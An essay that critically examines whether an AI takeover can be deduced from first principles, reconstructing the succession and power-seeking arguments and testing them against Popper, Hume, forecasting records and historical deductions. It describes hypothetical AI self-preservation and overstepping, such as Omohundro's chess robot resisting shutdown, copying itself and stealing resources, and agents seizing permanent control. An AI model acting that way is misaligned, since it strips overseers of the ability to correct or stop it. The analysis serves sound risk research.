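# Can an AI takeover be predicted from first principles?

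## What does it mean to deduce an AI takeover from general principles?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over the world's future, by force or by gradual transfer, and humans can no longer take it back. Experts disagree about how seriously to take it. Of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the possibility of an existential threat from AI seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous". The philosopher Adam Bales reports this split in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

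One way to forecast an AI takeover is to measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate. Another is to make a first-principles argument, which derives a prediction from general claims held to be true of any such case. Two such arguments matter most. According to the succession argument, control passes to the most intelligent entities because nobody can stop their development and greater intelligence brings power. According to the power-seeking argument, people will build capable AI with goals that conflict with human ones, and the AI will seek and gain control to achieve those goals. Both arguments usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at practically every mental task that matters.

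### Validity and soundness

To deduce a conclusion is to draw it from premises that would guarantee it if they were true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn. She does not own a Honda, so she owns a Saturn. The argument is valid because its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound only if the premises are also true, and to know that we need evidence about which cars Elizabeth owns, not just logic.

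A deductive argument can still depend on empirical premises, which are true or false depending on how the world happens to be. Deduction makes the step from premises to conclusion certain, but not the premises themselves. Anyone who doubts that Elizabeth lacks a Honda should also have some doubt about the argument's conclusion that she has a Saturn.

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. If Elizabeth owns both cars, the second premise is false and the argument is unsound, but there is still a Saturn in the garage. Similarly, refuting an argument for an AI takeover removes one reason to expect a takeover but doesn't show that none will happen.

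People rarely state every premise they use. Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness* explains that the usual remedy is to supply whatever premise would make the argument valid. Any argument becomes valid once somebody adds "if all that is true, so is the conclusion", so the hard part is finding a missing premise that a person could have some independent reason to believe. Both takeover arguments, as their proponents state them, need several unstated premises.

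### How extrapolating a trend differs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, works mainly from trends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one of its methods, which uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at leading companies. The group estimates how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extends the curve to the level it associates with fully automated coding. If uplift today is *u*, the threshold is *U* and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)). In an invented example, if uplift is 1.5 today, the threshold is 9 and the doubling time is six months, then (uplift − 1) must grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or two years.

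*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's dates in November 2026. The group started from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They inferred that AI itself was responsible for a 1.7-fold acceleration. They then forecast when the "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI. A linear extrapolation of the recent rate of progress put this at or before the end of 2027, and an exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report put it in mid-2028. Overall, the group forecast that the milestone will likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

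Forecasts of this type give dates, so new measurements can quickly prove them wrong. Even the group's most aggressive model had given a probability below 4% to an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred less than three months later. The forecasts also cover only capability. Predicting when a machine researcher will arrive doesn't settle who will be in charge afterwards, so Lifland and colleagues rely on a separate judgement that companies are not on track to align such a system with human aims.

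A first-principles argument, by contrast, can conclude that humans will lose control of AI but can't say when. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledge this. On the book's companion website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* distinguishes easy calls from hard ones and counts the timing of dangerous AI as hard. It draws a comparison with the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have added that the first would be ready in six years. The book's easy call, in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it".

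An undated prediction is about what happens eventually, and its strength depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A forecaster can predict the date from a trend and the loss of control from general principles.

### The succession argument

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial, error and reward), gave the argument its neatest form in 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

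- S1: No government or organisation governs humanity with one will.
- S2: Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
- S3: They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
- S4: Over time, the most intelligent entities gain resources and power.

From these Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is more or less inevitable.

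All of these premises are empirical. S1 describes present politics, and it has to stay true for as long as the research takes. S2 and S3 are forecasts about what scientists will manage and choose to do. S4 looks more like a law, but an empirical one, since we can imagine without contradiction a world in which the most intelligent beings have little influence. The question is whether our world could be like that.

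The argument is also not yet valid. Sutton presumably begins with S1 because a single world authority could forbid the research. But the lack of such an authority does not rule out other things halting the work, so the argument also needs the premise that no treaty, disaster or loss of interest will stop development for good. The AI Futures Project leaves this open by making its forecast conditional, but Sutton has to assert the premise because he wants an unconditional conclusion.

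S4 is also missing two premises. The first is that the systems come to hold power in their own right. A company that owns a superintelligent trading system may collect all the money the system makes, in which case the company has gained the resources. The second is that systems that gain power will gain so much that humans cannot take it back, since a system could keep gaining power without ever reaching that point.

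Even then, the conclusion would fall short of an AI takeover, because the argument also allows for augmented humans. If people enhance their own minds with AI and remain the most intelligent beings, all four of Sutton's premises may be true while humans of a sort keep control. To derive a takeover from S1 to S4, one has to add that machines alone will surpass augmented people, or that augmented people will no longer count as human. Sutton doesn't need to choose between these, since he is not predicting a disaster. He allows for both good and bad outcomes, and he wants any change to be voluntary rather than imposed. Patel accepted all four steps in the interview but was still worried. He pointed out that someone in Russia in the 1900s who agreed that change was needed would still have wanted to know which change.

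The idea is much older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent the newspaper The Press a letter signed "Cellarius", now known as *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler asked what would succeed humanity in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". That machines would one day rule was "simply a question of time". Butler expected them to rule kindly, much as people keep horses and dogs, since machines would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them. The letter nevertheless calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if anyone says this is impossible, that proves servitude has already begun. This argument resembles S1 in that the machines win because nobody is in a position to stop them. But Butler relied heavily on a trend as well as on principle, contrasting the "gigantic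 strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants.

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's theme but did not argue from a trend. He asked the audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible. If so, he argued, they would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and they would soon surpass human abilities. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a radio broadcast the same year, Turing said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Historians disagree about how far he was joking. The mathematician I. J. Good later developed the idea that machines might improve on their own design into that of an "intelligence explosion".

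### The power-seeking argument

Butler and Turing expected machines to take control but said little about what would motivate them. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, even when their goals look harmless. In a talk on the same subject, reproduced on his website Self-Aware Systems (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its makers design it very carefully, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. It would do this without ill will, because it cannot win games while switched off and more computing power helps it find better moves.

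Philosophers have since named the parts of this reasoning. An agent is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effect on its goals. It wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another. For the chess robot, winning is a final goal and staying switched on is an instrumental one. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument widely known, relies on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is right, intelligence alone does not make a machine benevolent. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

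Put together with the later work of Yudkowsky and Soares and of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the argument runs:

- P1: People will build highly capable AI agents.
- P2: Some of these agents will have goals that conflict seriously with human ones.
- P3: Such goals give the agents reason to take control.
- P4: They will succeed.

The conclusion is that AI takes over. No single author states the argument in exactly these words. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, covers similar ground in six premises and gives each a probability. He also describes the systems in P1 more exactly. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy; they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world; and that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over humans would achieve. An excellent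 translation program could fail to meet the last two conditions and pose no threat of this kind. MIRI argues that superintelligence would meet them more or less automatically, because solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is conditional. Adler points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence will not kill anybody if AI progress tapers off before reaching it. P1, an empirical claim about what people will do, turns their warning into a prediction. MIRI's institutional forecast is also conditional. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments fail to intervene.

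P2 is about misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system has and those its makers or users want it to have. P2 includes the word "seriously" because misalignment comes in degrees. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned, but not in a way that should worry anyone. How far the goals of real systems will differ from the intended ones is again an empirical question. So is whether P4 is true, which depends on what the agents can do and how people defend themselves.

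P3 is the premise closest to a general principle. Someone who knows an agent's goals and situation can work out a good deal about what would help it without observing it. But an agent may not do what would help it, which leaves a gap in the argument, because P3 gives the agent only a reason to take control and P4 assumes that it tries. Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent can likewise have a reason to seize power and a stronger reason not to. And if it does seek power, it may want only a little.

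A valid version therefore needs at least one more premise between P3 and P4, stating that some of these agents will find their reasons for taking control strong enough to act on, and will seek control on a scale that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls a claim of roughly this strength "catastrophic goal pursuit" and thinks the leading arguments fail to establish it. The argument also needs a premise that the AI keeps control, since an AI that held power for a week before engineers regained it would not have taken over in the relevant sense. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which reconstructs nearly the same reasoning, fairly describes the argument in this form as "suggestive but not watertight".

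The two arguments can fail separately. S1 to S4 don't involve conflicting goals, and under them an AI could end up controlling the world without ever wanting to. P1 to P4 don't require a general law that intelligence leads to power, only the claim that these particular agents would win.

### What counts as a takeover

Some authors use "takeover" to mean a violent seizure, in which AI systems overcome human resistance by force and gain control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought in all three. This can happen without any abrupt event. It also counts as a takeover once people can no longer reverse it.

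People could also hand over control voluntarily, if they decided that machines would govern better. Whether that is a takeover depends on whether they could later reverse the decision. Consent does not remove the problem, because a generation that gives up control permanently also gives it up for its children. Carlsmith sets voluntary transfers aside and is concerned only with disempowerment imposed by systems that people have lost control over. Sutton's conclusion covers both voluntary and imposed transfers.

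Bales uses "takeover" more narrowly than this, for AI systems actively seizing power, and asks what humans would lose if it happened. He distinguishes three losses:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Not all power over others is illegitimate; a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent, and for its good, does not dominate it.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can no longer get food or shelter or form social ties.
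- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Humanity could be left with no say in nearly everything that happens, even if nobody is incapacitated. Bales, for example, imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well on them while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

The distinctions expose a mistake that is easy to make with either argument, which is to infer that humans will lose power because AI will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss. Bales shows that this inference uses "power" in two senses. The power that helps an agent reach its goals is power *to* do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves others healthier and more capable. Only illegitimate power *over* others requires a loser.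 The mistake is easy to make with S4 because it refers to gaining resources and power.

Bales has to add empirical claims about future AI to repair the inference. He lists ten that bear on it, though not all of them need to be true for humans to end up radically disempowered. One is that some systems will have goals that stretch over long periods and huge quantities of resources, since a system with a modest goal has little use for the whole of civilisation. Another concerns what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI systems are strong enough to rule people but still weak enough to need human labour or fear human resistance. Only systems in this zone have a motive to rule people. Far stronger systems might not bother, but an insatiable one could still do great harm by taking the resources people live on.

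Bales distinguishes extinction from all three losses, although they are linked. Extinction would ordinarily bring disenfranchisement, because dead people can't shape anything. Disenfranchisement would remove one protection against extinction, which is that people who want the species to survive now make many important decisions. But AI systems could rule forever over a thriving human population, which is roughly what Butler expected. And a plague designed with AI's help could kill everyone and leave no AI system in control of anything.

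## Can an outcome be predicted when the steps towards it cannot?

Neither takeover argument explains how a takeover would happen. S4 leaves open which machines gain power and how, and P4 is only the claim that some agents succeed. It seems odd to be confident about an outcome while knowing nothing about the steps towards it.

People often correctly predict an outcome without knowing the steps towards it. They rely on particular knowledge to do this, and it is not obvious that anyone has the equivalent knowledge about AI.

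### Endpoints that are easier to predict than paths

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. A person would have to play chess at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but can easily predict that it will beat them. The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on the *If Anyone Builds It* website extends this to AI systems that act in the world at large. As they get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach whatever outcome they are steering towards.

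If Anyone Builds It argues that the loss of control to AI is easy to predict but that its date is hard to predict. The record of dated forecasts supports the claim about the date. The book recounts that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when they answered in 2021, in 2037 a year later and in 2033 a year after that. Superforecasters, who consistently do well in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. But these failures don't show that the loss of control itself is easy to predict, since it could be as hard to predict as its date.

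Long before the book, Yudkowsky had explained what makes such a call easy. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either man, namely the one that looked best to him. Because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he still expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

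In the same essay, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in another district and took a different route. He says he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* found nothing mysterious in this, since a thermostat also makes an outcome predictable. We can predict that a room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat responds to temperature changes caused by the weather or guests.

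The Elo rating system lets chess players estimate the outcome numerically. A player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, one character tells another that he would need a rating of 2330 to have 40–60 odds against somebody rated 2400, and the formula gives 0.40 for that 70-point gap. For a gap of 2,000, roughly Stockfish's lead over a decent club player, it gives about one in 100,000, though the formula is only a rough guide for gaps that large.

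Some endpoints are predictable although nothing is steering towards them. If someone drops 20 grams of ice at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 80°C in an insulated cup, nobody can say which molecule will leave the ice next, but the ice will melt and the water will end up at about 65°C. It takes 334 joules to melt a gram of ice and 4.18 to warm a gram of water by one degree, so the final temperature is (200 × 4.18 × 80 − 20 × 334)/(220 × 4.18). *The Structure of Opacity* makes the general point that a thermodynamic description of a gas gives its pressure and temperature because it leaves out the detail about individual molecules. The prediction still depends on the amounts. If the cup held 200 grams of ice and 20 grams of hot water, only about a tenth of the ice would melt, and someone who knew only that hot water melts ice would wrongly expect all of it to melt.

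Stockfish and melting ice reach their endpoints in different ways. Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. The best reply was that gravity never lets water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. Stockfish does the equivalent whenever it sacrifices a piece to win the game. A pinball can also get stuck on a faulty bumper, where a capable agent would look for a way round. The power-seeking argument relies on agents of this sort. In the succession argument, power ends up with the most intelligent whether or not anyone aims at that result, which is more like ice melting.

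### What chess has and AI lacks

In chess and on the drive to the airport, the forecaster knows the goal. Nobody knows what a future superintelligence will want, and its skill won't reveal this. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that minds very good at prediction will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, while minds very good at steering will often pursue different goals. So the chess comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but a takeover follows only if that involved taking control. P3 is meant to fill this gap. If nearly every goal involves taking control, a forecaster can predict a takeover without knowing the goal.

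Chess also guarantees a conflict, because it has exactly two players and one can win only if the other loses. P2 is the claim that humans and AI systems would be opposed in this way, so the comparison is no evidence for it. The world might also contain many AI systems with different goals, some of them working for people.

The rules of chess are fixed, too, and it isn't clear which side looser rules would favor. Stockfish can't give itself a second queen, whereas a superintelligence might find options nobody had thought of. But in the real world, people choose the starting position, and even Stockfish will lose to an amateur if it starts with few enough pieces.

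Chess players also know how large the gap in skill is from thousands of recorded games, whereas the definition of superintelligence leaves open how much its greater ability would help in a struggle for control. Anyone who infers P4 from superior intelligence is assuming that controlling the world is more like chess than like noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a careful child. AI Impacts notes that chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow into large ones, limits how well anyone can do at some tasks. The stronger side can still win despite such limits. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes chess positions that engines misjudge badly, and Stockfish still easily beats every human who plays it.

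Finally, the prediction about the cup of ice assumes that the cup is closed off from its surroundings, and it would fail if someone put the cup in a freezer. AI development is not closed off in this way, since wars, elections and recessions can all interrupt it. Physicists also have laws about energy and heat that have passed countless tests, and nobody has a comparably tested law that the intelligent gain power.

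"But how would it win?" is therefore a weak objection to P4 once someone has granted that the AI is far more capable than us, opposed to us and free to act. Those three claims need defending, and the chess example simply assumes them.

### Popper on prophecy

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that nobody could know enough about society to predict the course of history. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history develops according to laws towards a fixed end, which he attributed to Marx. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Science mostly produces the conditional kind. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because they have conditional laws and know that the right conditions hold, and they know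 this because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Popper thought such systems were rare in nature and was sure that modern society is not one.

Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is conditional, which is the form Popper approved of, but adding P1 makes it a prophecy. Sutton's conclusion that succession is inevitable is a prophecy from the start. S1 requires present politics to continue, so it treats a changing system as stationary.

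Popper's condition seems too strict for some everyday predictions. A busy city is neither isolated nor stationary, and the friend still reaches the airport because he corrects for whatever happens on the way. But the drive is recurrent, whereas a permanent loss of human control could happen only once. People have made trips to the airport millions of times, which is how Yudkowsky knows that well-meaning friends with local knowledge usually arrive.

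Popper had another argument, which he regarded as a strict refutation of historicism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. It starts from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. We cannot predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow, the argument continues, because anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Popper concluded that we cannot predict the course of history. He later published what he considered a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. He also said that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, which leaves room for testing economic theories, for example.

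The development of AI depends on the growth of knowledge, so the argument applies to it if the argument is sound. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* contends that it isn't. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, we lack it by definition, but we can still predict some of what people will come to know. Early in the twentieth century, for instance, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. And even if we can't foresee everything important about the future, we may foresee one important thing. The article accepts that unforeseen knowledge will very probably shape history, but denies that logic proves it.

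This reply is convincing, but it supports S2 more than P4. S2 is like the television prediction because it requires researchers to work out how intelligence works, but doesn't require us to know now what they will find. P4 requires that nobody discovers a reliable way of keeping control before it is too late, which is hard to predict if we can't foresee discoveries.

*Revisiting Popper* (2009) defends Popper's conclusion on different grounds. It argues that societies are contingent mixtures of actions and structures rather than systems governed by laws, so sociology and economics cannot supply theories that predict large historical change. A defender of the power-seeking argument could answer that if a superintelligence became powerful enough, the future would depend less on this mixture and more on what the superintelligence wanted. That may be true after a takeover, but a forecaster would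 still have to predict whether the mixture leads to one.

Predictions about society can also change what they describe. According to *An epistemic free-riding problem?* (2004), a hallmark of Popper's approach is the idea that social scientists belong to the society they study, so their claims may affect it in ways that make the claims false. Yudkowsky and Soares hope their warning will change the outcome in this way. If it led governments to ban superintelligence, there would be no takeover, but their claim about what would happen if someone built it could still be right.

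### The need for experience

Conditional predictions also face a problem raised by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that we learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody who saw gunpowder for the first time could have worked out by reasoning alone that it would explode. "A superintelligence would take control" is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so on a Humean view no amount of reasoning can justify much confidence in it. Hume also warned against predicting long chains of consequences, because something is bound to upset them. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* calls this sort of caution "conservative epistemology" and suggests that differing attitudes to it may be the main reason machine-learning researchers disagree about AI risk.

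The premises of the takeover arguments generalise from people, other animals and existing software. S4, for instance, is hard to imagine without the example of humans dominating other species. The objection would be decisive if the arguments drew on no experience at all. As it is, the doubt is that these generalisations may not extend to an AI so different from the cases they are based on.

Yudkowsky, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), replies that nobody predicts anything from observation alone. He invents a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, who points out that all past investors got back 144% of their money after two years and dismisses every warning as unfalsifiable theory. An epistemologist answers that two explanations fit the payments equally well. The fund may be honest and growing by 20% a year, since 1.2² = 1.44, or it may be a fraud that pays early investors with later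 investors' money. The spokesman can predict future payments from past ones only by assuming that the fund is honest, which is also a theory. By the same reasoning, someone who expects AI never to take over because it hasn't done so yet is relying on a theory about why it hasn't.

Yudkowsky shows that the sceptic needs a theory too. Hume would have had to agree, since he argued that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past. But the epistemologist who predicts that a Ponzi scheme will collapse has an advantage over anyone forecasting superintelligence, because people have watched many such schemes collapse. Yudkowsky's theory of AI doesn't yet have the kind of record that makes the theory of fraud so credible.

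### Three kinds of risk estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider how good a theory would have to be. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability.

An inductive estimate depends on a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers, for example, predict a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

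A deductive estimate needs a model of the world that both sides trust. Such a model exists for asteroid impacts, but for few other catastrophes. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can work out how often large ones should occur. Nuclear test data and some physics give the size at which an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Even this deduction relies heavily on observation. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and nobody has a trusted model of either.

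Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede the point in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, where they compare today's AI to alchemy rather than chemistry, although they expect that science can eventually understand intelligence. They take the field's immaturity as a sign of danger, which is reasonable because alchemists had little control over what they made, but alchemists were also bad at deducing the results of their experiments.

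That leaves subjective estimates, for which the forecaster gives no method but may have a good track record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Track records can't show which group is right. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below ε = 1%. This affects only a fraction ε of the events and barely changes the score on those. Telling the two forecasters apart by their scores would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

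Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such numbers. They write about extinction, but predicting a takeover poses the same difficulty, because it too depends on progress and governance. First-principles arguments don't have to produce a number, however. The passenger on the way to the airport is right to expect to catch the plane without a model of the traffic, because he has grounds for trusting the driver. A takeover forecast needs grounds of its own.

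### Doubt does not favour one side

The economist Tyler Cowen concludes from the same uncertainty that we should press ahead with AI. He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, so people who reason their way into fear of AI are under an illusion of predictability. He sees existential risk from AI as one distant possibility among many.

The writer Scott Alexander quotes this at length in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) and accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows how things will go, they will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, our total ignorance of its purpose would not reassure us. We also could not justify giving extermination a 1% chance by listing a hundred things the aliens might do, because the figure would depend on how finely we had divided up the other possibilities.

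Base rates don't support the argument either, because they depend on the reference class. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions when one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent successor that then wiped it out, which suggests a rate near 100%. People can keep proposing new reference classes indefinitely, a practice known as "reference class tennis".

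Alexander's rule of assigning 50% to a statement under total uncertainty has a similar defect. "AI takes over by force", "AI takes over gradually" and "AI does not take over" can't all have a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, so Alexander's estimate of a 33% chance of extinction has to rest on something else.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that they make the opposite mistake. They argue that nobody can estimate the risk, then state that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase it. Anyone who distrusts long-range deduction about AI should equally distrust the deduction that people will remain in charge, and so should be neither as calm as Cowen nor as certain as MIRI's leadership.

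### Famous deductions and what became of them

Szilard, whose letter about nuclear weapons is one of Yudkowsky and Soares's models, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reactions would multiply and give off enormous amounts of energy. The claim about neutrons was sound physics, but Szilard was guessing that such an element existed, and he spent years on the wrong candidates. Other scientists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, and early in 1939 he and Walter Zinn found that it releases extra neutrons. His reasoning would have been just as good if no element had behaved that way, but there would have been no bomb.

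In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently assumed that Newton's mechanics was correct and inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Berlin observatory then found Neptune where they had calculated. Le Verrier later applied the same method to irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet he called Vulcan, which does not exist. Newton's theory was slightly wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

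In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from its heat. He assumed that the planet began as molten rock at temperature *T* and had cooled by conduction ever since. If the temperature near the surface rises with depth at a rate *G*, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, the age is *T*²/(πκ*G*²). With *T* at about 3,900°C and *G* at about 1°C per 27 metres, this comes to roughly 98 million years. Kelvin allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million.

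The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's mathematics was correct, but he assumed that heat moved equally easily at every depth. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily in the deep interior. Radioactivity, a heat source unknown in 1862, undermined another of Kelvin's assumptions.

Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) is closer in subject to the takeover arguments. Malthus assumed that people need food and will keep having children at much the same rate. He reasoned that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by a fixed amount every 25 years. After 200 years the population would be 256 times as large and the food supply only nine times, so hunger, disease or restraint must always hold the population down. Since then the world's population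 has risen about eightfold, and people on average eat better. New fertilisers, machines and crops raised yields far beyond his limit, and birth rates fell as people grew richer. Both changes depended on knowledge that did not exist in 1798, much as Popper would have expected.

Deductions that something will never happen have fared no better. In October 1903 the New York Times reasoned that if evolution needed thousands of years to produce a flying bird, mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to produce a flying machine. This assumed that engineers work more slowly than natural selection. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later.

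A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because they were chosen for their fame and most failed deductions have left no trace. An author could make the method look good by choosing Szilard and Neptune, or bad by choosing Kelvin, Malthus and Vulcan. It also isn't obvious how to score the cases. Malthus, for example, described most of history before 1800 fairly well, and his admirers can say that the limit he described has moved rather than disappeared.

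The reasoning behind the failed predictions was usually valid. They failed because of a premise, often unstated, that nothing else would make a difference. The successful predictions used laws that had already passed many tests, and observations soon settled whether the predictions were right. In both respects, the takeover arguments look more like Malthus's argument than Le Verrier's work on Neptune, because they concern people, who learn and change what they do.

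### Five predictions about AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on a database of 257 AI predictions made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave dates for the arrival of AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they were made. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it is much harder to predict an insight than the results of steady work. This difficulty affects any date for S2, but not the claim that the insight will come at some point.

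They then examined five famous predictions, trying to judge each by what people knew at the time. Like Szilard and Malthus, the five are not a random sample. The earliest is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Its organisers thought that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were as expert as anybody could be, but they greatly underestimated the time needed. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who compared AI research to alchemy, correctly predicted that the methods of the day would fail to handle ambiguity and context. A sensible reader in the 1960s would have trusted the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus. But Dreyfus also went too far when he suggested that digital computers were nearing their limit.

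Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that machines had still not managed the Dartmouth tasks. Machines now use language fluently and solve many problems that only humans could solve then. The Dartmouth organisers' conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence has therefore held up far better than their timetable. This modestly supports the view that an outcome can be easier to predict than its date.

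According to the study, the Dartmouth error arose partly because nobody yet knew Moravec's paradox, the principle that what is easy for people is hard for computers and vice versa. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reports that nobody has tested this principle empirically and denies that it predicts which problems will be hard for AI. If so, even AI experts have been repeating an untested generalisation as though it were a law.

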